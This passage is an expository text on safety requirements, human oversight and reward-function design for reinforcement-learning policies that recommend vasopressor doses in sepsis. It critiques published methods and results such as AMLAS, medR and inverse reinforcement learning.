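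Standards bodies are still working out how functional safety should apply to AI in general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods without making them mandatory. It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A fixed limit on the doses a learned policy can give resembles the second arrangement.

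A successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use it together with existing functional-safety standards. Its third part, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. The car industry is further ahead and has had ISO/PAS 8800 since December 2024. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how that document adds a step to the ISO 26262 cycle in which engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system.

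### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a method for getting from the whole system's requirements to those of a learned model. The method has six stages, and the first two concern requirements.

In the first stage, the team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet. The team needs a description of the system, the component and the place where people will use the system. The requirements set for the component should not depend on any particular learning technique. In a self-driving car, for example, the component that detects objects might have to identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.

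Hawkins and colleagues allow other parts of the system to reduce what the learned component must achieve. These can include a redundant component that does not use machine learning, or a person who oversees the output or takes over when the model fails. But they say the allocation has to account for human weaknesses, such as automation bias.

In the second stage, the team turns each allocated requirement into one it can measure on the model. For the pedestrian requirement, the boxes that the model draws around people may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. AMLAS always requires both performance and robustness. Performance might mean locating a feature to within 5 pixels, and robustness might mean doing so in all the lighting conditions the car will meet.

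The team must then validate the requirements, usually through expert review or simulation, to check whether a system that met all of them would be safe. Testing the model does not replace this step, because a model can pass every test even when the requirements are too weak.

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down. An intensive-care doctor told to avoid sudden changes unless the patient needs one can decide at the bedside what that means. When a model takes over part of that judgement, someone has to choose the threshold for a sudden change months earlier, without seeing the patient.

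*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. However, AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and a sepsis policy has no such answers to learn from.

### What changes for reinforcement learning

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL, keeping the first stage and changing the second. Unlike an object detector, which reports what is in front of a car and leaves another component to decide what to do, a reinforcement-learning policy chooses the action itself. That action affects which states come next, so engineers can seldom tell whether one action in one state is safe without looking at the steps that follow.

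The more the policy controls, the more its requirements overlap with those of the whole system. Imrie and colleagues contrast a policy that drives a car completely with one that only steers.

Imrie and colleagues' own example is a simulated delivery vehicle under the policy's full control, so they assigned the system requirements to the policy unchanged. The vehicle had to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy ran out, have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting the obstacle, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 trials, it reached the destination 60.2% of the time, hit the obstacle 7.56% of the time, and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. They took these results as satisfying the requirements.

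The figure for unsafe zones doesn't support that conclusion. The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on every mission, because the hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the goods after about 20 steps. The team tested the average instead, and an average of 15.94 steps is compatible with many missions that spent well over 20 steps there. In a harder test, where the vehicle started close to the obstacle, it reached its destination in only 57.6% of trials and averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones.

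The paper also contains a small error that shows why somebody else should check each translation. Imrie and colleagues rewrote the requirements as formulas for a program that checks them mathematically, with code 2 for a collision and code 3 for arrival. The printed formulas swap the codes, so the first one requires at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The results are labelled correctly, so this is probably a printing error, but a program would have applied the formula as written.

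In sepsis, the policy's requirements only partly overlap with the system's. The goal "the dose shall not change suddenly" covers the pump and the nurse, but the policy controls only its recommendations. If a hospital connected the policy directly to the pump, as in an automatic insulin device, the policy would have to meet nearly the whole goal. Any part of the original allocation that depended on the doctor would then have to be reassigned.

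### Six requirements for the vasopressor policy

Jia and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to their sepsis policy. After considering the 19 causes of a sudden dose change, they examined the point where the policy's output reaches the doctor. They defined the dangerous failure there as "RL agent recommends a sharp change in dose" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They then derived six requirements, which are shortened here.

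| | Requirement | Problem it addresses | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose are close to clinician practice | The interface failure itself | Model development |
| R1 | The state contains enough information to control sudden changes | Inadequate description of the patient | Model design |
| R2 | An appropriate reward allows the policy to recognise the desired clinical outcome | Coarse reward | Model design |
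| R3 | An appropriate cost function penalises hazardous behaviour during training | Unsuitable cost function | Model development |
| R4 | The team optimises the training settings on validation data | Poorly tuned settings | Model development |
| R5 | Recognised criteria define the patient group | Unsuitable training data | Model design |

For R5 they used the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines suspected infection with a SOFA score of at least 2.

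Jia and colleagues allocate each requirement to a stage of work on the model, which shows the machine-learning engineers when to deal with it, but they assign none to the pump, the nurse or the doctor. They do describe protections elsewhere in the workflow, such as the pump's alarm and the nurse's practice of consulting the doctor about a worrying dose, and they leave mistakes in the input data to the design of the user interface. But none of these protections has a numbered requirement that an assessor could test. That is reasonable in a paper about designing a model, though a hospital would need those requirements too.

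The first training run showed that meeting the narrower requirements R1 to R5 does not ensure R0. Jia and colleagues described how each design choice satisfied its requirement, such as the patient features for R1 and a reward based on survival, SOFA and lactate for R2. They then ran the policy on 2,160 test patients and looked for changes of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses. The policy recommended at least one such change for 756 patients (35%), whereas the doctors' records showed one for only 60 (3%).

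This could happen because the team had no way to check terms such as "enough" and "appropriate" before training. Jia and colleagues then revised the features and the cost function. The revised policy recommended a large change for 170 patients (8%), and they concluded that it met R0.

### Rewriting R0

R0 contains no number, so whether 8% is "close" to 3% is a matter of opinion. The revised policy still made large jumps in almost three times as many patients as the doctors did, and an assessor who thought this too many could reject the policy under the same wording.

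It doesn't define a sudden change either. The threshold of 0.75 comes from the policy's five dose bands. The top band has a median of 0.786 µg/kg/min, so a move between no vasopressor and the top band exceeds the threshold. The lowest band above zero has a median of 0.04, so a jump from there to the top band is 0.746 and isn't counted, although its effect on the patient would be almost the same. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that doctors usually consider norepinephrine above 0.5 to be a high dose, so a threshold based on clinical effect might be lower.

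Comparing the policy with doctors is a defensible starting point, since Hawkins and colleagues list existing practice as one source for deciding how much risk to accept. But some of the 60 patients in the records may have collapsed suddenly and needed a much higher dose. A policy could match the doctors' 3% while making its dose jumps in patients who don't need them.

A testable version of the requirement needs a population, a measurement and a limit, and following AMLAS would also mean adding a robustness requirement. The numbers below are illustrative, and clinicians would have to justify the real ones.

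- Frequency: on the records of at least 2,000 adults with sepsis that the developers have not used before, the policy shall recommend a dose more than 0.75 µg/kg/min above or below the dose then running in no more than 4% of patients. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval shall meet this limit.
- Justification: two intensive-care doctors shall review each of these recommendations without knowing whether it came from the policy or the patient's record. They shall agree that at least 90% were clinically justified.
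- Robustness: withholding the latest value of any one laboratory test shall not produce a new change of this size in more than 1% of patients.

With 2,160 test patients, a policy would meet the frequency limit if it made large jumps in at most about 70 of them. If the published counts were measured the same way, the doctors would pass with 60 and the revised policy would fail with 170.

The requirement compares the recommended dose with "the dose then running" because comparing it with the previous recommendation could miss a large change in what the patient receives. Suppose a patient is receiving no vasopressor and the policy recommends 0.80. The doctor refuses, and four hours later the policy recommends 0.80 again. The two recommendations are identical, but accepting the second would still take the patient from 0 to 0.80 in one step.

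### Can the doctor carry the requirement?

Even a policy that met these limits could recommend a sharp change for 40 patients in every 1,000, and a few of those changes would be unjustified. A team might therefore assign a requirement to the doctor: "The doctor shall stop any sharp change that the patient does not need." To satisfy the two conditions for splitting a requirement, the doctor would have to be able to meet this one alone, and the doctor's mistakes would have to be sufficiently independent of the policy's.

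The most direct evidence comes from Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose a dose of fluid and of norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor could change their doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

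The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, although the doctors believed they came from a real AI system. Four of the six were safe, and the other two were unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both drugs. The first recommendation was always safe, so the doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

| Outcome | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
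| Doctor stopped the recommendation | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Average shift in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average shift in fluid dose (mL/h) | 40 | 80 |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes doctors who did not stop the recommendation but asked for senior help. The researchers think a senior doctor would most likely have rejected it, which is plausible, but nobody in the simulation played that role. If requests for senior help are not counted as rejections, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

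For safety equipment that has to act only occasionally, the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires a failure rate below one in ten when the equipment is needed. The doctors failed in about one in six cases, or about one in 12 if requests for help count as successes, which would just reach that level. The comparison is rough because the standard is for equipment, not people, but it suggests that a doctor's review can reduce a risk without being reliable enough to meet the whole safety requirement alone.

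Doctors might stop bad advice less often in practice than they did in the study. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate the rate. The doctors were also under no time pressure. One recommendation in three was unsafe, whereas a doctor using a good system might see hundreds of sensible recommendations before a dangerous one and check them less carefully by then. The doctors made only one decision for each patient, so the study did not test whether they would notice a sharp change from one step to the next.

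The simulation could also underestimate doctors because they could not examine a real patient or watch the response to a dose. They also chose hourly doses directly, whereas they would normally set a blood-pressure target and let the nurse adjust the drug.

### Automation bias and independence

Automation bias would break the independence condition if a bad recommendation made the doctor's own judgement worse. The simulation gives mixed evidence. Doctors stopped unsafe advice far more often than safe advice, so they were not simply following the advice. But unsafe advice still moved their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. With so few trials, the study could have missed a real difference.

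Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but not significantly more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They may have caught the bad doses simply by recognising that they were extreme. If so, they would be less likely to notice a dose that was plausible in general but wrong for that patient, and an explanation on the screen would not help much.

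Other people can weaken the check too. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of the decision. This persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, to let through the unsafe recommendation they had stopped. Two reversals are too few to estimate a rate. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, so a requirement that depends on junior doctors should include access to a senior colleague.

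On this evidence, a team should not relax the policy's own requirement merely because a doctor reviews its advice. The review adds protection, but the advice influences the doctor, and the policy and the doctor may both rely on the same faulty laboratory result. A team that wants to count the review as a safeguard should treat the doctor and the screen as one part and test them together. For instance, it could require doctors to stop or escalate at least 95% of unjustified sharp changes in a simulation where dangerous cases are rare and some of the bad doses are only moderately wrong.

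The recommendation can't have influenced the initial dose that the doctor records in Jia and colleagues' workflow, so that dose is a more independent check. Software could compare the two and require a senior opinion whenever they differ by more than a set amount. This would not catch an error in data that both the doctor and the model had used, or a case where the doctor's first choice was itself a dangerous jump in dose.

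## Writing the treatment goal as a reward function

One of the six requirements for Jia and colleagues' sepsis policy was a reward that lets the policy recognise the desired clinical outcome. To write such a reward, the designer has to choose the outcome, how heavily to count later results, which signals (if any) to reward during treatment, and the weight of each.

### The outcome and the time horizon

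Most sepsis rewards start with survival, but designers measure it over different periods. The AI Clinician used 90-day survival. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used survival to the end of the intensive-care stay, with +15 for a survivor and −15 for a death. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) defines its outcome as death within 90 days but describes giving the +15 reward at discharge. Survival to discharge and 90-day survival are different goals, because a patient can leave hospital and die a month later.

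Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue for the shorter period in *MEDR*. They say a policy should be judged only on outcomes it can control, and that one penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilising and discharging a patient was a mistake. But with the shorter period, a patient who leaves intensive care for a hospice, or with permanent kidney damage, counts as a complete success. Rewarding a short stay is no safer because, as Zhao points out, it can encourage premature discharge.

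The effect of the discount factor depends on the length of a step. With four-hour steps and a discount of 0.99, a reward at the end of a 72-hour record keeps 84% of its value at the first decision. Xu and colleagues use one-hour steps, and their published sample code also has a discount of 0.99. The same reward is then 71 steps away and keeps 49% of its value. A designer who copies a discount factor from a study with a different step length therefore changes the goal, because late rewards get a different weight.

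A reward given only at the end is also hard to attribute to particular doses. Suppose a patient receives 17 sensible doses and one dangerous one, and survives. All 18 decisions receive the same +100, so the algorithm can identify the bad dose only by comparing many similar patients who received different doses at that point. Riachi and colleagues note that such sparse rewards require more data and make off-policy estimates more variable, although they are simpler and harder to misspecify than the alternatives. Outcomes are also noisy, since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent care.

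### Rewarding each step

Designers therefore often add a reward at every step. The 2017 design combined the SOFA score with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Its step reward is:

r = C₀ · 1(SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0) + C₁ · (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

A prime marks the value at the next step, and the constants are C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2.

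- The first term subtracts 0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.
- The second subtracts 0.125 for each point by which SOFA rises, and adds 0.125 for each point by which it falls.
- The third rewards a fall in lactate and penalises a rise. The function tanh flattens large changes, so this term always lies between −2 and +2.

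The woman in septic shock from the earlier example had SOFA scores of 9, 9 and 7 at the start of her three steps. If her lactate was 4.0, 3.2 and 2.0 mmol/L at those times, the first step earns −0.025 for the unchanged SOFA score and 1.33 for the fall in lactate. The second step earns 0.25 for the fall in SOFA score and 1.67 for the fall in lactate.

Lactate dominates both steps. With these constants, a fall of 1 mmol/L earns as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the SOFA scale. The 2017 paper explains that the constants and the form of the equation are meant to keep the step rewards small beside the final ±15. That is a reason to limit their total, but it doesn't justify weighting lactate so much more heavily than organ failure.

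The formula also doesn't match its stated purpose. According to the paper, a good reward should penalise high SOFA scores, but the first term subtracts the same 0.025 whether the score stays at 1 or at 20. A score that goes from 9 to 10 and back to 9 incurs almost no penalty, while one that stays at 9 for both steps incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the less stable patient gets a slightly higher reward.

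*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses the same three constants and the same ±15, but it divides each patient's total by 10 and limits the result to ±2, so any total above 20 counts as 20.

SOFA has another weakness as a reward for vasopressor dosing. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SOFA's circulation component depends on the vasopressor dose, so the score reflects the treatment as well as the patient. In the original SOFA, a patient with a MAP below 70 mm Hg and no vasopressor scores 1 for circulation, while a patient on more than 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine scores 4. Starting the first patient on 0.25 µg/kg/min therefore adds three points, even if the patient needs the drug. Stopping it removes those points if MAP is still below 70 and no other organ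 score changes.

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is easy to measure and responds to a vasopressor within minutes, so it is attractive as a step reward. *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri) compared two policies trained on 20,496 intensive-care stays. One reward depended only on 90-day survival, and the other added a penalty whenever MAP fell below 65 mm Hg. The policy with the MAP penalty had the higher estimated value (a 95% lower bound of 88.64, against 86.01). In patients with low pressure, it recommended less fluid and more aggressive vasopressor doses.

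The higher value is weaker evidence for the MAP penalty than it appears. In principle, no policy can achieve better survival than the best policy for survival alone. If a policy trained on survival plus MAP scores higher than one trained only on survival, either the sparse survival reward was too hard to learn from or the estimates are wrong. The first explanation would support using MAP as a training aid. The second would mean the study mainly showed that rewarding higher blood pressure leads a policy to give more of the drug that raises it.

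### When step rewards outweigh survival

Some rewards depend on whether a measurement stays within a range. For patients on ventilators, *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) used a step reward that was positive when mean blood pressure was between 70 and 80 mm Hg and negative, but half as large, when it was outside that range.

A poorly weighted reward can score a patient who dies above one who survives. Suppose, for illustration, that a sepsis reward gives +1 for every four-hour step with MAP in a target range, +15 for survival and nothing for death. A patient who dies after 72 hours (18 steps) with MAP always in range scores 18, while one who survives with MAP in range for only two steps scores 17.

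In a hypothetical comparison, Plan A uses high vasopressor doses that keep MAP in range at every step but damage other organs, while Plan B allows a lower pressure at times.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in range | 18 | 10 |
| Chance of survival | 50% | 80% |
| Reward from steps | 18 | 10 |
| Expected reward from survival | 7.5 | 12 |
| Total | 25.5 | 22 |

A policy that maximises this reward chooses plan A, although 30 more patients in every 100 die than under plan B. Setting the reward for death to −15 reverses the choice, because plan A then totals 18 and plan B totals 19. But if plan A's survival were 60%, its total would be 21 and the policy would choose it again, although 20 more patients in every 100 would die than under plan B.

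This reward also favours long stays. A patient who recovers and leaves after 24 hours earns at most 6 + 15 = 21, whereas one who stays in range for all 72 hours and then survives earns 33. Lowering the step reward to 0.1 would reduce both problems but not remove them.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell published it in 1999, and Riachi and colleagues recommend it for medical rewards. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ(s), a number that says how promising a patient's state looks. It could be the negative of the SOFA score or an estimate of the chance of survival. Each step then earns its original reward plus a shaping term:

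F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a course of treatment with T steps, starting in state s₀, the discounted shaping terms are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything in between cancels in this way (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes), which leaves:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

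If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the shaping terms add only −Φ(s₀) to the total reward. This amount depends only on the patient's state on arrival, so no dose can change it. Every policy's total shifts equally, and the best policy stays the same. The same holds at each later decision, because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every dose.

Here is the calculation for the same patient, with Φ equal to minus her SOFA score and γ = 0.99.

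| Hours | Φ at start | Φ at end | Shaping term | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −9 | −9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4–8 | −9 | −7 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| 8–12 | −7 | 0 (final state) | 7.00 | 6.86 |
| Total | | | | 9.00 |

The total is 9, her SOFA score on arrival. It would still be 9 if her score had risen to 15 and she had died. But the algorithm receives a reward of 2.07 for the step in which she improved, so it can learn that the step went well before the final outcome. The points that SOFA adds for vasopressors cancel too.

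The guarantee holds only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the training, the potential depends only on the state (in this basic version), and the final potential is zero. The last condition is easy to break in sepsis, because many records stop at 72 hours with the patient still in intensive care. If the designer leaves the final potential at minus the last SOFA score, a record that ends at a score of 5 receives about 4.2 points less reward than one that ends at 0. Clinicians might want this penalty, but it adds a goal to the original reward.

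The 2017 formula doesn't meet these conditions, as Riachi and colleagues observe. Its lactate term gives a total reward of 4.57 for three separate falls of 1 mmol/L, but a penalty of only 1.99 for a single rise of 3 mmol/L. If a patient's lactate falls this way over three steps and returns to its starting level in the fourth, the net reward is 2.58 (ignoring discounting), although the patient is no better than before. Four such cycles would fit into 72 hours and earn about 10, two-thirds of the reward for survival, though no doctor could steer lactate like this. Under potential-based shaping, the same cycle would earn nothing, apart from small effects of discounting.

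Shaping preserves the errors in the original reward for the same reason that it preserves the best policy. If the original reward counts a survivor with permanent kidney failure as a complete success, so does the shaped version. If it gives +1 for each step in a target MAP range, plan A still scores highest. Shaping also can't correct confounding in the records. The guarantee applies only to the truly best policy, but an algorithm working from a few thousand records finds an approximation, which shaping may or may not improve, depending on how good the potential is.

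### medR

Xu and colleagues use the same mathematical form for a different purpose. Their system, medR, has language models write the reward function. They dropped the survival reward altogether, so the potential defines the goal instead of guiding the policy towards another one. The reward is:

R = γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

It has three components:

- *Survival* scores each important measurement from 0 to 1 by how close it is to a healthy value.
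- *Confidence* reduces the weight of a measurement as it gets older, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago says little about the patient now.
- *Competence* is the cost C(a), which rises with the dose. The constant λ sets its weight.

The potential combines the first two and shrinks over time, to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

A language model receives summary statistics for each variable in the records and chooses the most useful variables. The team repeats this several times, keeps the variables chosen in a majority of runs, and checks them with clinicians. The model then writes a set of candidate reward functions as code.

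Three metrics rank the candidate reward functions on past records. Survival fitness is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score that combines survival with the SOFA record. Confidence fitness is higher when the reward gives less credit to patients with old data. Competence fitness is the correlation between the reward and physiological improvement minus a penalty for the dose. The team chooses the candidate closest to the ideal from those that no other candidate beats on all three metrics.

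As printed, the survival metric adds credit for each step at which SOFA stays close to its value on admission, so patients lose credit for improving as well as for getting worse. A patient who enters with a score of 9 and recovers to 3 would get less credit than one who stays at 9. The accompanying text refers only to increases in SOFA, so this may be an error in the formula.

A more serious problem with the sample reward for sepsis is that, over a full 72-hour record, the best policy would give as little treatment as the algorithm allowed. The potential terms telescope, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one, while the dose penalties accumulate. In the sample code, the potential never exceeds 1 and halves every 48 hours. After 72 one-hour steps, with discounting, the healthiest possible final state is worth about 0.17. Each hour of vasopressor one band above the lowest carries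 a penalty of 0.06, so three hours at the start subtract more than a complete recovery could add. The team may have used other settings in training, but they report that medR's policies recommend lower doses than policies trained on conventional rewards.

medR was tested on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The scores are off-policy estimates, which give more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

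| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Trained on step rewards only | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Trained on both | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR (GPT-4 version) | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

Xu and colleagues describe these results as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over the doctors. But in sepsis, a conventional step reward based on SOFA achieves 76%, and its 95% interval overlaps medR's. In dialysis, a plain survival reward does about as well as medR. MedR clearly beats all three conventional rewards only in ventilation.

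The percentages also have no clinical meaning, so the 77.3% figure doesn't mean that 77.3% more patients would survive. The team scored every policy with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Adding a constant to that reward would change the percentages without changing any policy.

The paper's most useful finding is that candidate rewards that simply added conventional step rewards to an outcome often did well on survival fitness and badly on competence fitness. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a policy collecting bonuses for keeping patients stable without helping them improve, which is what one would expect from the arithmetic in the target-range example. However, the evidence is indirect, because the metrics measure how a reward scores past patients. The team did not observe a policy keeping anyone stable but unimproved.

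Reward functions written by a language model can still have known flaws. The team told the model to avoid variables that directly reflect treatment, yet the sample sepsis reward includes the SOFA score, which adds points for vasopressor use. When the team asked GPT-5 for a complete reward in one attempt, without medR's structure, the resulting sepsis policy scored −28.68, well below the policy trained on a conventional step reward.

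### Learning the reward from doctors

Another approach is to infer the reward from what doctors do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the recorded decisions would have been the best ones. (Researchers also learn constraints from demonstrations in a similar way.)

Many different rewards can explain the same decisions. Riachi and colleagues describe a study in which Yu and colleagues learned seven reward weights for sedation and for taking patients off ventilators. The resulting policy matched the doctors' sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A policy with seven equal weights matched them 53.5% of the time, although the learned weights were far from equal. Agreement with doctors therefore couldn't show which set of weights, if either, described what the doctors valued.

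The method also assumes that past treatment was close to ideal, which undermines the aim of improving on it. Riachi and colleagues warn that trying to fix this by learning only from patients who did well would leave mostly milder cases. If the difficult cases are kept, their bad outcomes can distort the inferred reward, because the method may treat the effects of severe illness as outcomes the doctors were willing to accept.

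Preference learning needs only comparisons between courses of treatment, so the doctors in the records can be fallible. The usual obstacle is the cost of asking clinicians for thousands of judgements. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, avoided this by using discharge summaries, which doctors write anyway. A language model read each summary and rated the course of treatment from 1 to 5:

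| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid or possibly preventable decline |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting complications |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

From 25,370 intensive-care stays, the team formed pairs with different scores. They trained a neural network to give each step a reward, r(s, a), so that the better-rated patient in a pair would have the larger total. If R₁ and R₂ are the two totals, the modelled probability of preferring the first patient's course is:

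P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Pairs with a larger difference in score, and summaries that said more about sepsis treatment, had more influence on the training.

Three clinicians checked 150 of the ratings and agreed with the model almost as closely as with one another (weighted kappa of 0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The learned reward correlated more strongly than a survival reward with recovery, measured as days free of organ support (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less strongly with death (−0.57 compared with −0.64).

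Tan and colleagues then trained policies on each reward and examined whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the policy's. The narrative policy performed about as well as the others for deaths and had the strongest association of the policies tested for organ support and recovery from shock. The ranking held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though effect sizes were smaller. The team acknowledge that these are associations. Doctors treat unusual patients differently, so patients whose doses were far from any sensible policy's may have done worse because they were sicker to begin with.

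The learned reward depends partly on how doctors documented and treated past cases. Doctors write a summary after they know the outcome, and describing a death as inevitable moves it from score 1 to score 2, so differences in documentation can change the reward. The network may also fail to separate a treatment's effect from the reason it was given. In milder cases, it consistently penalised higher doses, which could mean that the doses did harm or that doctors gave more to patients who looked sicker than their measurements suggested.

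The scale contains value judgements that were not learned from data. It ranks death after a long illness above a rapid death, so training favours the slower death. That may be reasonable when death is preventable, but some patients and families would choose the rapid death if death were certain.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that makes such trade-offs more explicit. Language models first propose a few measurable features, which for insulin dosing might include time at low glucose and the cost of treatment. EARS then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in no more than two features, collects judgments of which outcome in each pair is better, and calculates weights from those judgments. The outcomes don't have to come from patients or a simulator.

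Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on a simulated insulin task, measuring how closely its reward function's ranking of courses of treatment matched the ranking from a known true reward, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the true reward prioritized reducing health risks, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27, with a wide margin of error. When the true reward prioritized financial cost and the risk of death, EARS scored 0.89 and the language model 0.79. But another language model answered the comparison questions in these tests, and the researchers leave open whether people can judge imagined outcomes sensibly, especially ones that could never occur.

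### Weights as value judgements

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one benefit the policy should give up for another, however the designer obtains them. Zhao argues that the weights contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and that designers still have to make these judgements when the reward is learned from preferences or language.

Published weights can imply very different judgements. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a reward similar to the 2017 formula, with three changes. A one-point change in SOFA counts for 1 instead of 0.125, every step carries a penalty of 0.1 for each SOFA point the patient has, and the final reward is ±25. (The printed formula subtracts the next lactate value from itself, presumably by mistake.) Ignoring discounting, dividing each step reward by the difference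 between the final rewards for survival and death gives the loss in survival probability that would cancel it out.

| Change during one step | 2017 weights | 2022 weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA falls by 1 point | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Lactate falls by 1 mmol/L | 5.1 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

Under the 2017 weights, a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate in each of 100 patients offsets five extra deaths among them. Probably no clinician approved that exchange. The 2022 paper reports trying several sets of values before choosing one, but gives no clinical reason for the choice.

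A disagreement about values can change the recommended dose even when everyone accepts the same facts. In the earlier example, the patient had a 76.5% chance of survival under option A (more norepinephrine) and 69.8% under option B (more fluid). Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of survivors under A would need permanent dialysis, compared with 5% under B. On the scale from −100 for death to +100 for full recovery, the policy recommends A if the designer values survival on dialysis above about 14, and B if below. Tan and colleagues' scale gives new, lasting dialysis a score of 3, halfway between the worst death and a good recovery. If the scale's intervals are treated as equal, that score corresponds to a value of 0 and the policy would recommend B, although a patient who would gladly accept dialysis might want A.

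A policy can instead have a separate reward for each goal. Riachi and colleagues describe one by Cheng and colleagues for ordering blood tests, with rewards for SOFA, useful information, changes in treatment and cost. The method finds options that no other option beats on every goal, and a setting for each goal expresses its priority. The team still had to choose these settings, and adjusted them until the policy ordered roughly as many tests as doctors had, so past practice again became the standard.

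Zhao argues that studies should report sensitivity to the reward as a main result, not a minor check. If small changes to the weights produce substantially different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the specification and should not simply choose one of the policies. Zhao also asks designers to record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

For a sepsis policy, the team could ask doctors and former patients for a range of acceptable reward weights, retrain the policy across that range and report how often the recommended dose moves to another band. The team should compare doses and patient outcomes rather than estimated rewards, because each set of weights measures reward on a different scale. Tan and colleagues compared their policies on clinical outcomes for this reason. If a patient's recommended dose changes within the acceptable range, the system could show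 the doctor both doses and the value judgement that leads to each.

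## Adding penalties for hazardous doses

A survival reward discourages a dangerous dose only if patients in the records did worse after receiving it. Doctors rarely give such doses, and the patients who receive them are often very ill, so the records may contain too few examples or misleading ones. A designer can instead penalize the dose itself.

Two groups have published detailed attempts to penalise hazardous doses in sepsis treatment, both early experiments on past records. One penalised four kinds of underdosing and overdosing, and the other penalised sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

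### Four unsafe scenarios

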